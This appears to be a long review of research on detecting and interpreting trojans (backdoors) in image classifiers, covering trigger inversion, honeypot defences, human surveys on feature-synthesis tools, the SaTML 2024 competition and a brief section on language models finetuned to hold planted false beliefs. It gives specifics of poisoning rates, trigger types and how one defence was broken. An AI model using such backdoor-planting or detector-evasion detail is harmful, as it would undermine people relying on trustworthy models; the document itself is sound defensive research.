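The group also tested whether other people could use the images. Fifteen participants with a basic knowledge of machine learning judged whether networks from TrojAI Round 0 contained a trojan. Each of three groups had five people and a different tool:

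| Tool | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier | 89% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 68% |
| Saliency maps of clean images | 52% |

The groups were small, but the order makes sense because a saliency map can't highlight a trigger that isn't in the image. The 68% figure suggests that ordinary adversarial examples for these networks contain some visible hints even without smoothing.

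The regions that participants found suspicious also affected the network's answers. In the smoothing group, these regions caused the misclassification 97% of the time on trojaned networks and 6% on clean ones. Randomly chosen regions caused it 8% of the time on trojaned networks. This is better evidence than a plausible description, but it doesn't show that anyone had recovered the attacker's trigger. In the researchers' own tests, patterns that looked very different from the trigger sometimes worked better than it did. A trojan apparently makes the network respond to a range of patterns, as some of Neural Cleanse's reconstructions had already suggested.

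The method was also limited to patches. The researchers excluded TrojAI networks with filter triggers, which leave no suspicious region to pick out.

### Attacks that follow a planted weakness

All of these methods assume that an attack will tend to exploit the trojan. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Gotta Catch ’Em All* by planting trojans as a defense. In their "honeypot" method, the owner of a network plants a weakness and records the average embedding of images that contain its trigger. An attacker who doesn't know about the weakness then runs a standard attack. If the attack exploits it, the resulting image will have an embedding close to the recorded average, and the owner can reject the image.

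The group tried six attack methods on networks for digits, traffic signs, faces and CIFAR-10. When the defense protected one class and its filter rejected 5% of ordinary images, it caught at least 93.8% of the adversarial images for every combination of attack and network. In a traffic sign network without the planted weakness, adversarial images were not clearly more similar to the triggered images than ordinary ones were, so planting the weakness had changed the kind of adversarial images the attacks produced.

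Later studies found the same effect in trojaned networks. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that, in latent space, a trojaned network's adversarial examples closely resembled triggered images, while a clean network's did not. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) suggests that adversarial and triggered images activate the same neurons. The trigger can also outweigh an attack. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that triggered images keep the target label even after a perturbation that changes the labels of clean images.

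This is good evidence that adversarial search tends to find the strongest shortcut available, but which shortcuts are available depends on the attack's limits. In the honeypot experiments, the planted pattern had an opacity of only 10%, so it changed each pixel value by at most about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, which suits attacks that make small changes. An attack with a tight limit can't reproduce an opaque sticker, and will reveal it only if some fainter pattern activates the same latents.

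A trojaned network can also have weaknesses other than its strongest shortcut. Shan and colleagues proved that an image whose embedding is close enough to the planted one will fool the network, but they did not prove that every attack must produce such an image. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detection rate of their basic defense to 0%, so the networks still had other weaknesses. A strong trojan can draw the attack away from weaker trojans and natural vulnerabilities, so an analyst may need several rounds of searching and repair, as with Neural Cleanse.

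### Later tests and what replaced these methods

The methods differ in what they require and in how much they show a person:

| Method | Clean images | Other networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two attacks | Two to five per class | None | A verdict and the target class |
| Its data-free variant | None | None | The same, plus a picture that may show the trigger's shape |
| Cassandra | 500, or none | Many trojaned and clean networks | A verdict and often the target class |
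| Borji's averages | Optional | One clean network | An average image for each class |
| Smoothing | Some test images | None | Images with suspicious regions |

"None" is slightly generous for the first two, because choosing a good threshold requires some networks whose status is known.

The data-free variant did badly in a later comparison in *FreeEagle* (2023), which proposes a competing detector. The comparison used networks with several kinds of trigger and set thresholds to allow about 5% false alarms. Over all the networks, the data-free variant found 11% of the trojans, compared with 28% for Neural Cleanse and 65% for FreeEagle. On CIFAR-10, it found at most 3% for any kind of trigger, no better than flagging networks at random.

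It did much better on an ImageNet subset, finding 76% of universal patches and 90% of universal filters. *FreeEagle* suggests that the method works better on deeper networks, perhaps because their reconstructions are clearer. But the networks also differed in their training images, so depth may not be the reason. Triggers that work only on images of certain source classes were harder to find. Detection rates for these were 18% to 38% on the same subset, because the method, like Neural Cleanse, looks for a change that works on any image.

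The comparison also casts doubt on the earlier result for Neural Cleanse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where it found six of ten trojans and wrongly flagged five of ten clean networks. In the *FreeEagle* tests, it found 90% of universal patches in VGG16 networks with no false alarms. The advantage of comparing two attacks was therefore probably smaller than it first appeared, but *FreeEagle* didn't test the two-attack version.

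Cassandra's TrojAI results come from the program's easiest rounds. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) explains that Round 1 had five classes, and its polygon triggers worked on all of them. Rounds 2 and 3 had up to 25 classes, added photo filters as triggers, and included trojans that affected only one or two source classes. The 2021 Cassandra paper didn't include these rounds, although other researchers were already using them.

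According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the program eventually settled on trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the network's weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) trains logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate trojaned from clean networks. Like Cassandra, it needs a collection of both, but it works directly on the weights, without an attack. This is convenient for a buyer who only wants to know whether a network is trojaned, though anyone who wants to know what the trigger looks like still has to search for an input.

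## A test of interpretability tools with twelve planted trojans

When a search produces a picture of the trigger, a person still has to recognize what the picture shows. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues measured how often people do. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, ran nine synthesis methods on it, and asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from the results.

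### Faults with a known cause

A copy/paste attack can confirm that a feature such as colored balls has an effect. But to mark each interpretation right or wrong, researchers need a planted fault, whose cause they already know.

The test also resembles the practical problem of using a tool to learn how a network behaves on inputs the analyst has never seen. Casper told Filan that convenience mattered too, since researchers can choose any trigger and plant it in many ways. The paper presents the test as one way to gain evidence about a tool, not as a sufficient measure of its value.

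### Twelve triggers in one network

The group took a trained ResNet50 and trained it for two more passes over the ImageNet training images, some of which they had poisoned. They picked the target classes at random, along with the source classes for triggers that work on only one class. The success rates below are for validation images that contain the trigger:

| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Success rate |
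|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |
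| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

For each patch trojan, the group pasted a 64-by-64-pixel picture into one in every 3,000 training images, or about 430 of ImageNet's 1.28 million. They varied the patch's color, added noise and chose a random location each time. They also blurred its edges, because otherwise the network might have learned to respond to a sharp square outline instead of the picture.

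The style trojans use style transfer, which redraws a photograph with the colors and textures of another picture. A piggy bank in the jellybean style keeps its shape but looks made of jellybeans. The poisoning rate was again one in 3,000.

For the natural-feature trojans, the group used an object detector to find training photographs that already contained a fork, for example, and changed their labels but not their pixels. They relabeled about one in every 1,500 training images. These trojans are probably the most realistic of the 12, because a network can learn the same kind of association from biased data. They also fire much less often, which Casper attributed to the detector's mistakes and to the many shapes, positions and orientations in which forks appear, whereas a patch always shows the same picture.

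Half of the patch and style trojans are universal and half are class-universal. To plant a class-universal trojan, the group balanced every poisoned image with a correctly labeled image from a different source class that had the same trigger. The network therefore had to learn to output "orangutan" when a green star appears on a wallet and to ignore the star on anything else.

After the extra training, accuracy on clean images was 2.9 percentage points lower. This loss is much larger than in the digit classifiers of Gu and colleagues, but it covers all the trojans together, including four more that the group kept secret for a competition. Some of it may also come from the extra training itself.

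### Heat maps compared with an edge detector

Before testing synthesis, Casper and colleagues tested 16 feature attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, so each method only had to highlight the trigger. They used 100 images and two trojaned networks, the ResNet50 and a VGG19. Ten of the methods rely on gradients, and the other six change parts of the input and record the effect on the output.

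The group scored each heat map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a map that was 1 where the patch was and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, a simple program that marks where brightness changes sharply. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so a heat map that scores no better provides little evidence about what the network is doing.

Most of the methods did little or no better than the baseline. Five did somewhat better on average, but only occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the network's output changes. This suits a compact trigger such as the smiley emoji, because covering it should remove most of the network's confidence in "bullfrog". The researchers warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that act together.

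The scoring may underrate the other methods. A patch covers about 8.2% of the image. Suppose a heat map highlights exactly a quarter of the patch, such as the eyes and mouth of the smiley, and nothing else. The correlation is only 0.48, even though someone looking at that map would identify the trigger at once.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that should avoid this problem. They start with an image that contains a trigger and restore the pixels that the heat map highlights to their original values. If the network's prediction returns to normal, the map has found the pixels that mattered, even if it missed the rest of the patch. They also criticize an earlier trojan-based test for not guaranteeing that the trigger alone changed the prediction. That concern applies here too, since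 a large patch can change the prediction by covering the object.

Casper agreed with Filan that an analyst who already had images with the trigger could just look at them, and that this might work better. The low scores are still surprising, because the methods only had to highlight a conspicuous cartoon face.

### Nine methods of synthesizing a trigger

The synthesis methods received no triggered images, but the researchers told them the target class and, for class-universal trojans, the source class. Each method made 100 images per trojan, and the group kept the ten with the best loss. Seven methods came from earlier work:

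- **TABOR**, the trigger inversion method of Guo and colleagues. The group first reproduced its original results on small triggers, then tuned it for ImageNet. For the style trojans, they let it change the whole image.
- **Four kinds of feature visualization**, which optimize an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Two target the neuron for the trojan's target class, and two target inner neurons. In each pair, one builds the image from waves of different frequencies (the Fourier version) and the other generates it with a small neural network called a CPPN.
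- **Adversarial patches**, made by optimizing pixels as Brown and colleagues did.
- **Robust feature-level adversaries**, made by perturbing the latents of an image generator.

To choose the inner neurons, the group doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the class scores and measured how much the target class's score rose. They then visualized the ten neurons with the largest effect.

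The other two methods were new. SNAFUE searches for natural photographs that the network represents similarly to the generator's patches. RFLA-Gen trains the generator's weights, whereas the original method searches for one perturbation of the generator's latents at a time. The trained generator turns each new random input into another adversarial patch, so an analyst can quickly produce many and keep the best. The patches also look different from those of the original method, although both methods start with an image generator.

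### How often people recognized the triggers

The group ran ten surveys of 100 people each, one for each of the nine methods and one that showed images from all nine. Nobody took more than one survey. The participants were English-speaking adults who do online tasks for pay, and they received no explanation of how the tools work. For each trojan, they saw ten images and chose which of eight options the images most resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The options were pictures for the patch and style trojans and words for the natural features. The group included an extra question with an obvious answer to identify participants who weren't paying attention, and excluded their responses.

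The last column gives the published averages. Averaging the published scores for each type of trigger gives the other three:

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Target neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Target neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
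| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

With the best single method, people identified the trigger 47% of the time on average. If some people recognized the trigger and everyone else guessed at random, about 39% recognized it. This seems low, given that people were told the target class and chose from a list of possible answers. Results varied widely between trojans. With robust feature-level adversaries, 99% of people identified the sandwich and 1% identified the jaguar.

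How a method represents an image appears to matter as much as what it optimizes. Both target-neuron methods maximize the same class's activation, but people scored 12% with the Fourier images and 37% with the CPPN images. On natural features, the three methods that use an image generator or real photographs scored between 71% and 80%, while no other method exceeded 45%. These three are better at producing things that look like objects, and the natural-feature triggers were objects such as forks and donuts. Casper pointed out that the more a method limits itself to familiar images, the less able it may be to find a trigger unlike anything in the data its generator learned from.

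The target-neuron CPPN images did best on patches, and 97% of the people who saw them identified the smiley emoji. This method doesn't optimize anything on photographs of a source class, so its success is some evidence against the idea that attacking source images reveals more than simply visualizing the target class. That idea may still hold for similar classes such as bees and flies, but the classes in this test were mostly unrelated.

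Visualizing inner neurons worked worse than visualizing the target neuron when the images were made with CPPNs, and the two methods did equally badly with Fourier images. The researchers suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, while each neuron also responds to things unrelated to the trojan. The poor results were also partly due to the visualization software, which sometimes failed and returned a blank gray image. If all ten attempts failed, participants saw the gray image.

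No method reliably revealed the style trojans. Patches and pasted photographs cover only part of an image, so they can't exactly reproduce a style trigger, which changes the entire image. This doesn't explain why the target-neuron visualizations also failed, since they fill the whole image.

Averaged over the nine methods, people identified the two universal patches 43% of the time and the two class-universal patches 24% of the time. With only two patches of each kind, the gap could easily be due to the particular pictures used.

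The small number of trojans also makes the ranking uncertain. With 100 people per question, the standard error of a single score is at most 5 points, but scores vary far more from one trojan to another. Because of this variation, the best method's average over the 12 trojans has a standard error of about 11 points. The method's 5-point lead over RFLA-Gen could disappear with a different set of trojans. Its 29-point lead over TABOR is more likely to be real, because it is about twice the standard error of that difference.

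### Combining the methods

Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the highest average, 49%, though the difference from the best single method wasn't statistically significant. Casper and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a toolbox of methods rather than look for one best method. The detailed scores support this. For every patch and natural feature, at least one method led 69% or more of its participants to the right answer. But if an analyst could pick the best method for each of the 12 trojans, the average would be 72%, well above the 49% from showing all nine methods together.

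People who saw the images from all nine methods didn't get close to that. RFLA-Gen's images alone led 86% of people to the donut, but only 45% chose it when shown all nine sets. The useful images were mixed with eight other sets, and participants had no way to know which to trust. An analyst would have the same problem. One way to decide would be to test each candidate on the network, for example by pasting donuts into photographs and checking whether the answer changes to "spoonbill".

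SNAFUE also missed some triggers even when they were among the images it searched, a failure that the survey doesn't measure. In a separate run, the group added the four actual patch triggers to SNAFUE's collection of photographs, and SNAFUE returned the right trigger among its ten best images for only two of the four trojans. A natural photograph is useful only if it shares the trigger's effect on the network, so a search that often misses the trigger itself will probably miss more distant matches too.

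### How multiple choice affects the scores

A person can choose the right answer without recognizing anything. TABOR had the highest average on the style trojans, 27%, and 45% of the participants who saw its images correctly chose the jellybeans, although the researchers say its images for these trojans essentially looked like random noise. They suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct picture more than the other options. This is plausible for the jellybeans, since multicolored speckles look more like jellybeans than like most things.

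The right baseline for such a question may therefore not be 12.5%. To find it, the group could have run each method on a clean network for the same target class and asked people the same question. If 40% still chose jellybeans, TABOR's 45% would mean very little. The apple question would need the same control, because its alternatives included a goat, clouds and shoes, so any round red shape might have been enough for people to choose apples. The donut question was harder because all seven alternatives were other baked goods.

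Wrong answer options can also mislead people when the image is useful. Only 1% of participants identified the fork from RFLA-Gen's patches. Casper told Filan that the patches looked something like a pile of spaghetti in front of gray stripes, and that most people chose "bowl". He thought he would have chosen "fork" himself, because he knows that stripes often have a strong effect on networks and would have noticed that they looked like tines. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect the participants' lack of experience. When Casper informally quizzed colleagues on patch trojans, they usually got about two out of four right. He thinks the survey results are probably a lower bound on how well people can do with these tools.

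Another problem is that the test counts only the trigger as a correct answer. Filan observed that most images a network labels "dog" are pictures of dogs, so it would be odd for a synthesis method to produce the trigger instead. A visualization for "cicada" that shows transparent wings might accurately reflect how the network usually recognizes cicadas, but it wouldn't help anyone choose the correct answer, "fork". A low score therefore doesn't show that the tool's other information is false.

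### Replacing people with CLIP

Surveys are slow and expensive, so the group also gave the questions to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the correct trigger ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the method. The researchers conclude that people are better judges than CLIP for now.

The two scores aren't directly comparable. A person who only slightly favors the correct answer, say "fork", gets full credit for choosing it, whereas CLIP's score is its confidence in that answer. If CLIP had 30% confidence in "fork" and 10% in each of the seven other options, it would score 30%, even though it would be right if it had to choose one. For most methods, the group also computed CLIP's confidence for each image separately and averaged the results, while people could compare all ten images and look for common features. CLIP probably was worse than people, but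 the published gap is too large. Current models that can reason about several images together would be a better test of whether the judging can be automated.

### Whether planted trojans are easier to find than natural faults

Casper and colleagues warn that real debugging may be much harder than their test, because planting a trojan tends to create an especially strong association between the trigger and the output. They cite Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, who define the strength of a feature as

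strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the network's average output on images with the feature when k of its training images contain it. A strong feature is one for which each additional training image makes a large difference. The group then looks for trojans by finding the strongest feature in the training data.

But that paper assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature, arguing that an attacker could use any stronger feature as a more effective trigger. It also argues that, without such assumptions, triggers can't be distinguished from ordinary features. In one of its examples, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier with nothing planted in it answer "tennis ball", so natural associations can evidently be strong too.

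The survey results also don't show that stronger trojans are consistently easier to find. The natural-feature trojans fired only 31% to 43% of the time, yet the best methods revealed them far more often than the style trojans, which fired 82% to 100% of the time. It seems to matter more whether a method can draw the trigger in a form that people recognize. The low firing rates could also understate how strongly the network responds to a clearly visible fork, because they include photographs in which the fork is small or hidden, or in which the object detector was wrong.

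Research on language models raises a related concern, that models with planted behaviors may be poor substitutes for models that acquired theirs more naturally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained further to give them a specific behavior, such as treating false claims about baking cakes as true. The study compared each model's activations on the first few words of unrelated text before and after this training. The average difference was enough to reveal what the training had been about. An AI agent with this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only question the models.

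But mixing ordinary data into the extra training mostly removed these traces, and Casper and colleagues had in effect done this. By the stated poisoning rates, less than 1% of their training images were used to implant trojans, and the rest were ordinary ImageNet photographs. Such traces also couldn't have helped directly, because none of their nine methods compares the network with an earlier version.

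The tools had a clearer advantage in being given each trojan's target class, which an analyst debugging a real network usually doesn't know. Making ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 10,000 images to inspect, nearly all of them from classes that have no trojan. A search for class-universal triggers would have to cover 999,000 pairs of source and target classes. A detector such as Neural Cleanse might narrow the search first, but the result would then depend on both the detector and the interpretability tool.

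The test also favors the tools because it uses only triggers that people can see and name. Casper said the group chose such triggers for convenience, since people can't judge a reconstruction of something they can't perceive. The test therefore can't measure whether a method finds non-robust features.

*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*, the report on the later competition, calls benchmarking with trojans "a basic sanity check". This seems right when a tool succeeds, because it could still fail in practice. A tool's failure is harder to interpret, because the survey was also difficult for other reasons. For example, participants had no training, and only one answer received credit.

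### Networks with other kinds of anomaly

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, had tested interpretability tools on a wider range of faults, without asking people to identify anything. They collected 24 anomalous ResNet-50 networks. Six had trojans, and four had learned to rely on a class number printed in the corner of some training images. Three were trained without any images of one class, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. The other ten were trained in unusual ways, such as adversarial training, that changed their behavior on nearly all images. For comparison, they also trained 12 normal networks that differed only in their random starting points.

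They tested four attribution methods and caricatures, which synthesize an image that exaggerates what a layer responds to in a given photograph. If a tool reflects how a network behaves, its output for an anomalous network should look different from its output for normal ones. For each photograph, they computed

anomaly score = (average distance from the normal networks' visualizations) / (average distance between the normal networks' visualizations)

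using a measure of distance that agrees fairly well with human judgments of similarity. A tool detected an anomaly if the network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

All five tools detected most of the networks with unusual training. They did much worse on the subtler faults:

| Tool | Trojans (6) | Printed class numbers (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
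|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They next checked whether a tool's anomaly score was higher on images that a network handled abnormally, such as those with a trigger. For trojaned networks, the attribution methods ranked a random triggered image above a random normal one at least 94% of the time. Most of the caricatures did so close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. So the caricatures showed that something was wrong with every trojaned network, but they usually didn't show which images caused it.

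The attribution result is consistent with the poor performance of heat maps against the edge detector because the two experiments measure different things. Denain and Steinhardt test whether the heat map for a triggered image differs from the maps that normal networks give for the same image, while Casper and colleagues test whether it matches the outline of the trigger. A map can change a great deal when the trigger is present and still cover the wrong area. Denain and Steinhardt interpret Casper and colleagues' result as showing that most attribution methods could roughly locate the trigger, even though the methods failed to beat a simple baseline.

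Their results for the other faults are better evidence that trojans are an easy case. The attribution methods that did so well on trojans scored 40% to 81% when the fault was a missing class, and 42% to 85% for the printed class numbers. A tool that finds trojans reliably may therefore miss faults that come from gaps or biases in the training data. For half of these trojans, the attacker also poisoned an unusually large share of the training data, 30% to 50%, compared with one image in 3,000 for the smiley emoji.

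Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, so they treat a failure as strong evidence against a tool and a success as weak evidence for it. Their normal networks are nearly identical, which makes any anomaly stand out. A buyer with only one network and nothing to compare it with couldn't compute the score.

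## The 2024 competition to identify trojans in an image classifier

Casper and colleagues had planted 16 trojans in their ResNet50 but published the triggers of only 12. In September 2023 they invited other researchers to study the network in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports what the entrants found by the March 2024 deadline.

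### Naming a trigger without a list of options

The first challenge was to beat 49%, the share of correct answers in the earlier survey when people saw images from all nine methods. Each entrant submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 known trojans, and the organizers showed them to 100 people, who answered the same kind of eight-option questions. The second challenge was to name the four secret triggers by any means, with one guess per trojan.

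The secret trojans are a better test than the 12 published ones. Entrants knew the published triggers, so they could adjust a method until its images for the target class "cicada" looked like the trigger, a fork. They couldn't do this with the secret trojans, and they had no list of possible triggers to choose from. They did know each target class and that every trigger was an object that appears naturally in photographs.

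These were the guesses. The percentages give the share of images containing the trigger that the network assigned to the target class:

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower (24.2%) | Carrot → drum (32.2%) | Chair → coho salmon (17.6%) | Potted plant → punching bag (40.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
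| FEUD | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) |

Some of the wrong answers may still describe the network correctly. Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so the network may well associate them with those classes.

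SNAFUE's result also suggests how much the multiple-choice format had helped. In the earlier survey, 77% of people who saw its photographs chose the right natural-feature trigger. Here the entrant who used it, Nguyen, named one of four. Someone who thinks of boxing gloves and doesn't find them among eight options can still move on to the potted plant. (This is one person and four trojans, so the comparison is rough.)

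The trojans that worked least often weren't the hardest to find. Four of the five entries identified the chair trojan, which worked on only 17.6% of images, while three identified the potted plant trojan, which worked on 40.0%.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's page of rules and results, ranks RFLA-Gen2 first in the survey, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. RFLA-Gen2 set a new record, above 49%. None of the other entries reached the old record, and the best of them, FEUD, averaged about 45%. The order was different for the secret trojans. TextCAVs identified all four, and Prototype Generation identified as many as FEUD. A method's developers can evidently get more from its output than survey participants can.

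### Training a generator and comparing it with a clean network

RFLA-Gen2 is a modified version of RFLA-Gen, which trains an image generator to produce adversarial patches and had averaged 42% in the earlier survey. Yun and colleagues started with BigGAN and repeated these steps:

1. Generate a patch and paste it into a photograph.
2. Run the trojaned network on the result and measure how far its answer is from the target class.
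3. Adjust the generator's weights to reduce this error, with a penalty if the patch looks like the target class.

They then used a clean network to decide which patches to trust. A trojan can make a network confuse the target class with ordinary classes that resemble the trigger. Suppose the trojaned network has 2% confidence in "lawn mower" for photographs of ladles, while a clean network has 0.01%. The difference suggests that the trigger looks like a ladle. For natural-feature trojans, the team checked whether the trojaned network classified a generated patch, shown by itself, as one of these confused classes. They also compared patches by their success rate and picked the best from several training runs.

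Two of the team's answers, "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", are ImageNet classes, which fits a method that interprets patches through the network's own classes. A trigger that resembles none of the 1,000 classes would be harder to interpret this way. But the team also identified the carrot, which has no class of its own.

It's unclear how much the clean network contributed to the record. UNIST (2024), the South Korean university where the team works, credits the win to careful tuning of the method's settings and better visualization. The competition didn't test RFLA-Gen2 without the clean network, so tuning and repeated training runs could explain much of the improvement over RFLA-Gen.

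### Describing a trigger and redrawing it

FEUD ("feature embeddings using diffusion"), from a group at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to make an ordinary adversarial patch easier to recognize. It works in three stages. The first optimizes a patch's pixels to make the classifier output the target class. This stage also rewards contrast and penalizes both differences between neighboring pixels and resemblance to the target class, measured using five example images. In the second stage, a CLIP-based program captions the patch. In the third, a diffusion model redraws the patch, guided by the caption.

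Moore and Shriver published the captions with their code, and the TrojAI program's final report gives the survey score for each trojan. Some examples:

| Trigger | Target class | FEUD's caption, shortened | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish patch | Albatross | A clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Fork | Cicada | A fork on a plate with a fork | 85% |
| Strawberry patch | Goose | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
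| Apple | Bucket | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |
| Jaguar style | Vizsla | A dog standing in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Wood grain style | Capuchin | Many birds sitting on a tree branch | 5% |

The result for the fork is an improvement, since only 1% of people had identified it from RFLA-Gen's patches. But the captions can also mislead. A vizsla is a breed of dog, so FEUD seems to have described the target class for the jaguar trojan despite the penalty. The caption for wood grain is as definite as the one for the clownfish, so a reader can't tell from the wording which to believe.

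Redrawing the patch can make such a mistake worse. If the caption names the wrong object, the diffusion model may turn a vague patch into a clear picture of that object. The apple's score of 3% is well below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so FEUD's output apparently made people less likely to choose the right answer. A copy/paste test of the redrawn object would catch many of these errors.

FEUD's scores average 59% for patches, 63% for natural features and 12.5% for styles, the last of which is the same as guessing. The group designed it mainly for patches, so its failure on styles isn't surprising, but the other entries did badly on them too. Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now reveal patch and natural-feature trojans, but that style trojans are still hard to reveal. They suggest that either current techniques can't interpret styles well or these particular triggers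 are too hard for survey participants to recognize. None of the secret trojans was a style, so the results on them don't help to decide between these explanations.

### Synthesis with weak assumptions

Generators and diffusion models are biased toward familiar-looking images. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) avoids this by optimizing the pixels directly. It starts with a random image and adjusts it until the network assigns every class about the same probability. It then raises the target class's score while randomly moving and distorting the image, with a small penalty on differences between neighboring pixels.

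They aim to make images that the network processes much as it would photographs. To test this, they made images for 11 classes and compared the images' latents with the average latents of 100 photographs of each class. In a ResNet-18, the rank correlation averaged 0.54, compared with 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class. For three example classes, images made from waves of different frequencies scored only 0.22 to 0.33. This may help explain why people in the earlier survey found such images so hard to interpret.

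The comparison with photographs is less impressive than it sounds, because every photograph has its own background and pose, which move its latents away from the average. A picture with only what the class has in common can therefore be closer to the average than a real photograph is.

This aim also conflicts with searching for trojans. A typical photograph of a cicada contains no fork, so an image that produces typical cicada latents probably won't either. The pair had a similar problem in the competition, where maximizing the class score tended to hide trojans behind the stronger features of ordinary class members. They replaced the score with a cosine similarity objective and rewarded variety among the images, but this didn't fully solve the problem. They write that the method may be hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

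*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the organizers' invitation to entrants, predicted that strongly constraining the images would be useful because people can recognize all the triggers. The survey ranking fits this prediction, since RFLA-Gen2 came first and Prototype Generation last.

### Searching through words

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) found all four secret triggers without synthesizing an image. It instead ranks words by how strongly the network associates each one with a class. It uses CLIP, which gives an image and a matching description similar embeddings. It trains a linear map h to convert CLIP embeddings into the target network's latents in the layer before the class scores, and a second map g to convert those latents back.

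For images, they can check both maps directly, because each image has an embedding in both networks. A piece of text has an embedding only in CLIP. They therefore also require that g(h(text)) come out close to the original text embedding, so that h can't discard what the text says. The network's sensitivity to a concept c for class k is then

wₖ · h(CLIP embedding of c)

where wₖ is the list of weights that turns the latents into the score for class k. The dot product gives the rise in that score when the latents move in the concept's direction. Once the maps are trained, testing a new word requires no photographs and very little computation.

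Most of the words with high sensitivity describe the class itself. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the top entries for "bullfrog" are various frogs, toads and turtles. To bring out the trojans, Nicolson subtracted the sensitivity of a clean ImageNet network. Suppose the lawn mower class has these values:

| Concept | Trojaned network | Clean network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
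| Engine | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Spoon | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

"Spoon" ranked first by the differences, although it ranked last by the trojaned network's own values. For the survey, the program displayed the top five concepts for each class.

TextCAVs uses a gradient, as adversarial attacks do, but it doesn't search for an input that makes the network fail, so adversarial search is only one way to find a trojan of this kind. The main limitation of TextCAVs is that it would miss a trigger outside its vocabulary, whereas a synthesis method might produce an image of that trigger. A language model generated the initial vocabulary by listing things similar to each ImageNet class, and a person could add to it.

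### Tubes and pacemakers in chest X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a fault more like those that arise by accident. They trained a network to recognize several conditions in chest X-rays, including atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. They then trained a second network without any images of patients who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. This network could learn to identify atelectasis by the device instead of the collapsed lung.

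As concepts, they used 5,000 sentences from the radiology reports that accompany the images. For each network, they ranked the sentences by sensitivity for atelectasis and read the top 50. Support devices appeared in 13 of these sentences for the ordinary network and 44 for the biased one. The share related to atelectasis itself was 56% for the ordinary network and 4% for the biased one.

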